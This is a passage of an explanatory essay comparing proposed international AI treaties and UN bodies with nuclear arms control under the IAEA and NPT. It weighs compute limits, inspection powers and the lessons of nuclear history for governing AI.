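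Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have written the most detailed proposed treaty. It would prohibit training AI with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because otherwise developers could keep making progress below the limit. The halt might last decades.

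Under this very strict treaty, inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year in each country. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, using the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

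The draft makes up for this partly by giving both countries all the data that inspectors collect, and partly by allowing military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear plants as a precedent, but it is a discouraging one because the bombing left inspectors knowing less about Iran's uranium.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The Baruch Plan lacked it too. Their treaty is fairer than that plan in one respect, because both rivals would stop at the same time, but Scher and colleagues concede that it would still give up the American lead in AI.

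In an appendix, Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route, which they call hypothetical. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. Then they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They would test inspection methods and negotiate limits only after that. The first steps are about as modest as Belfield's, and the main disagreement is over the goal. Belfield wants an agency that promotes advanced AI safely, while Scher and colleagues want one that stops it until researchers know how to control it.

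### What the UN can do now

*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two bodies the UN already has for AI governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, brings governments together with researchers and campaigners. At that meeting Secretary-General Guterres announced several initiatives, including a pledge on child safety, a fund for AI and a network to help countries build AI skills.

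The panel can warn governments, and in September it told them that existing safeguards were "unravelling". But neither it nor the Dialogue can enter a data centre, demand a company's records or order anyone to stop training a model. The IAEA's Statute gave that agency inspection powers that went unused at first, whereas the panel and the Dialogue have no such powers to use later. The UN is, in effect, starting to promote AI before it has any means to control the technology.

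The Security Council could make rules that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. On 23 September, Sam Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and asked for global standards (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Trump had rejected international governance of AI the day before.

### Grounds for optimism, or luck?

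Backovsky and Bryson call the IAEA and the NPT one of the most successful attempts to govern a new technology, and also say that "we cannot wait 12 years" for an AI equivalent. The best evidence for the success they describe comes from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which finds that no country has acquired nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT, although seven members tried.

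That record is impressive, but it is not all due to inspectors. Countries that wanted the bomb could stay out of the treaty, as India, Israel and Pakistan did, or leave it, as North Korea did. The same work reports that ordinary comprehensive safeguards did not detect secret plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

The limited spread of nuclear weapons before those safeguards is even harder to credit to the agency. By the mid-1970s, only six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built bombs in secret. That was far fewer countries than President Kennedy had feared, even though West Germany and Japan were still outside comprehensive safeguards. Most governments had held back because a bomb was expensive and slow to build, or because they had an ally to protect them. A weak agency was tolerable partly because the technology spread slowly. AI models are easy to copy, so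 an AI agency may not have as much time to gain inspection powers.

Luck probably mattered too. The Soviet Union began to support inspections within months of the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened both superpowers without destroying them. A plan to add powers "when politics allow" may depend on another crisis that frightens governments without causing a disaster. The Hugging Face attack was perhaps a small crisis, but it did not persuade the American government to accept international rules.

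The IAEA started weak and gained power, but not every weak agreement does. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, still has no inspectors. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount that the Soviet Union belonged to the convention while secretly developing biological weapons, until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposal for verification, partly to protect its companies' secrets. AI developers would be just as keen to guard theirs.

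The nuclear case therefore supports founding an AI agency early, but gives much less support to delaying inspections. American officials could have invited the IAEA's inspectors to practise on American reactors from the beginning. A government that hosts a leading AI company could make the same offer with a data centre before anyone agrees on a treaty.
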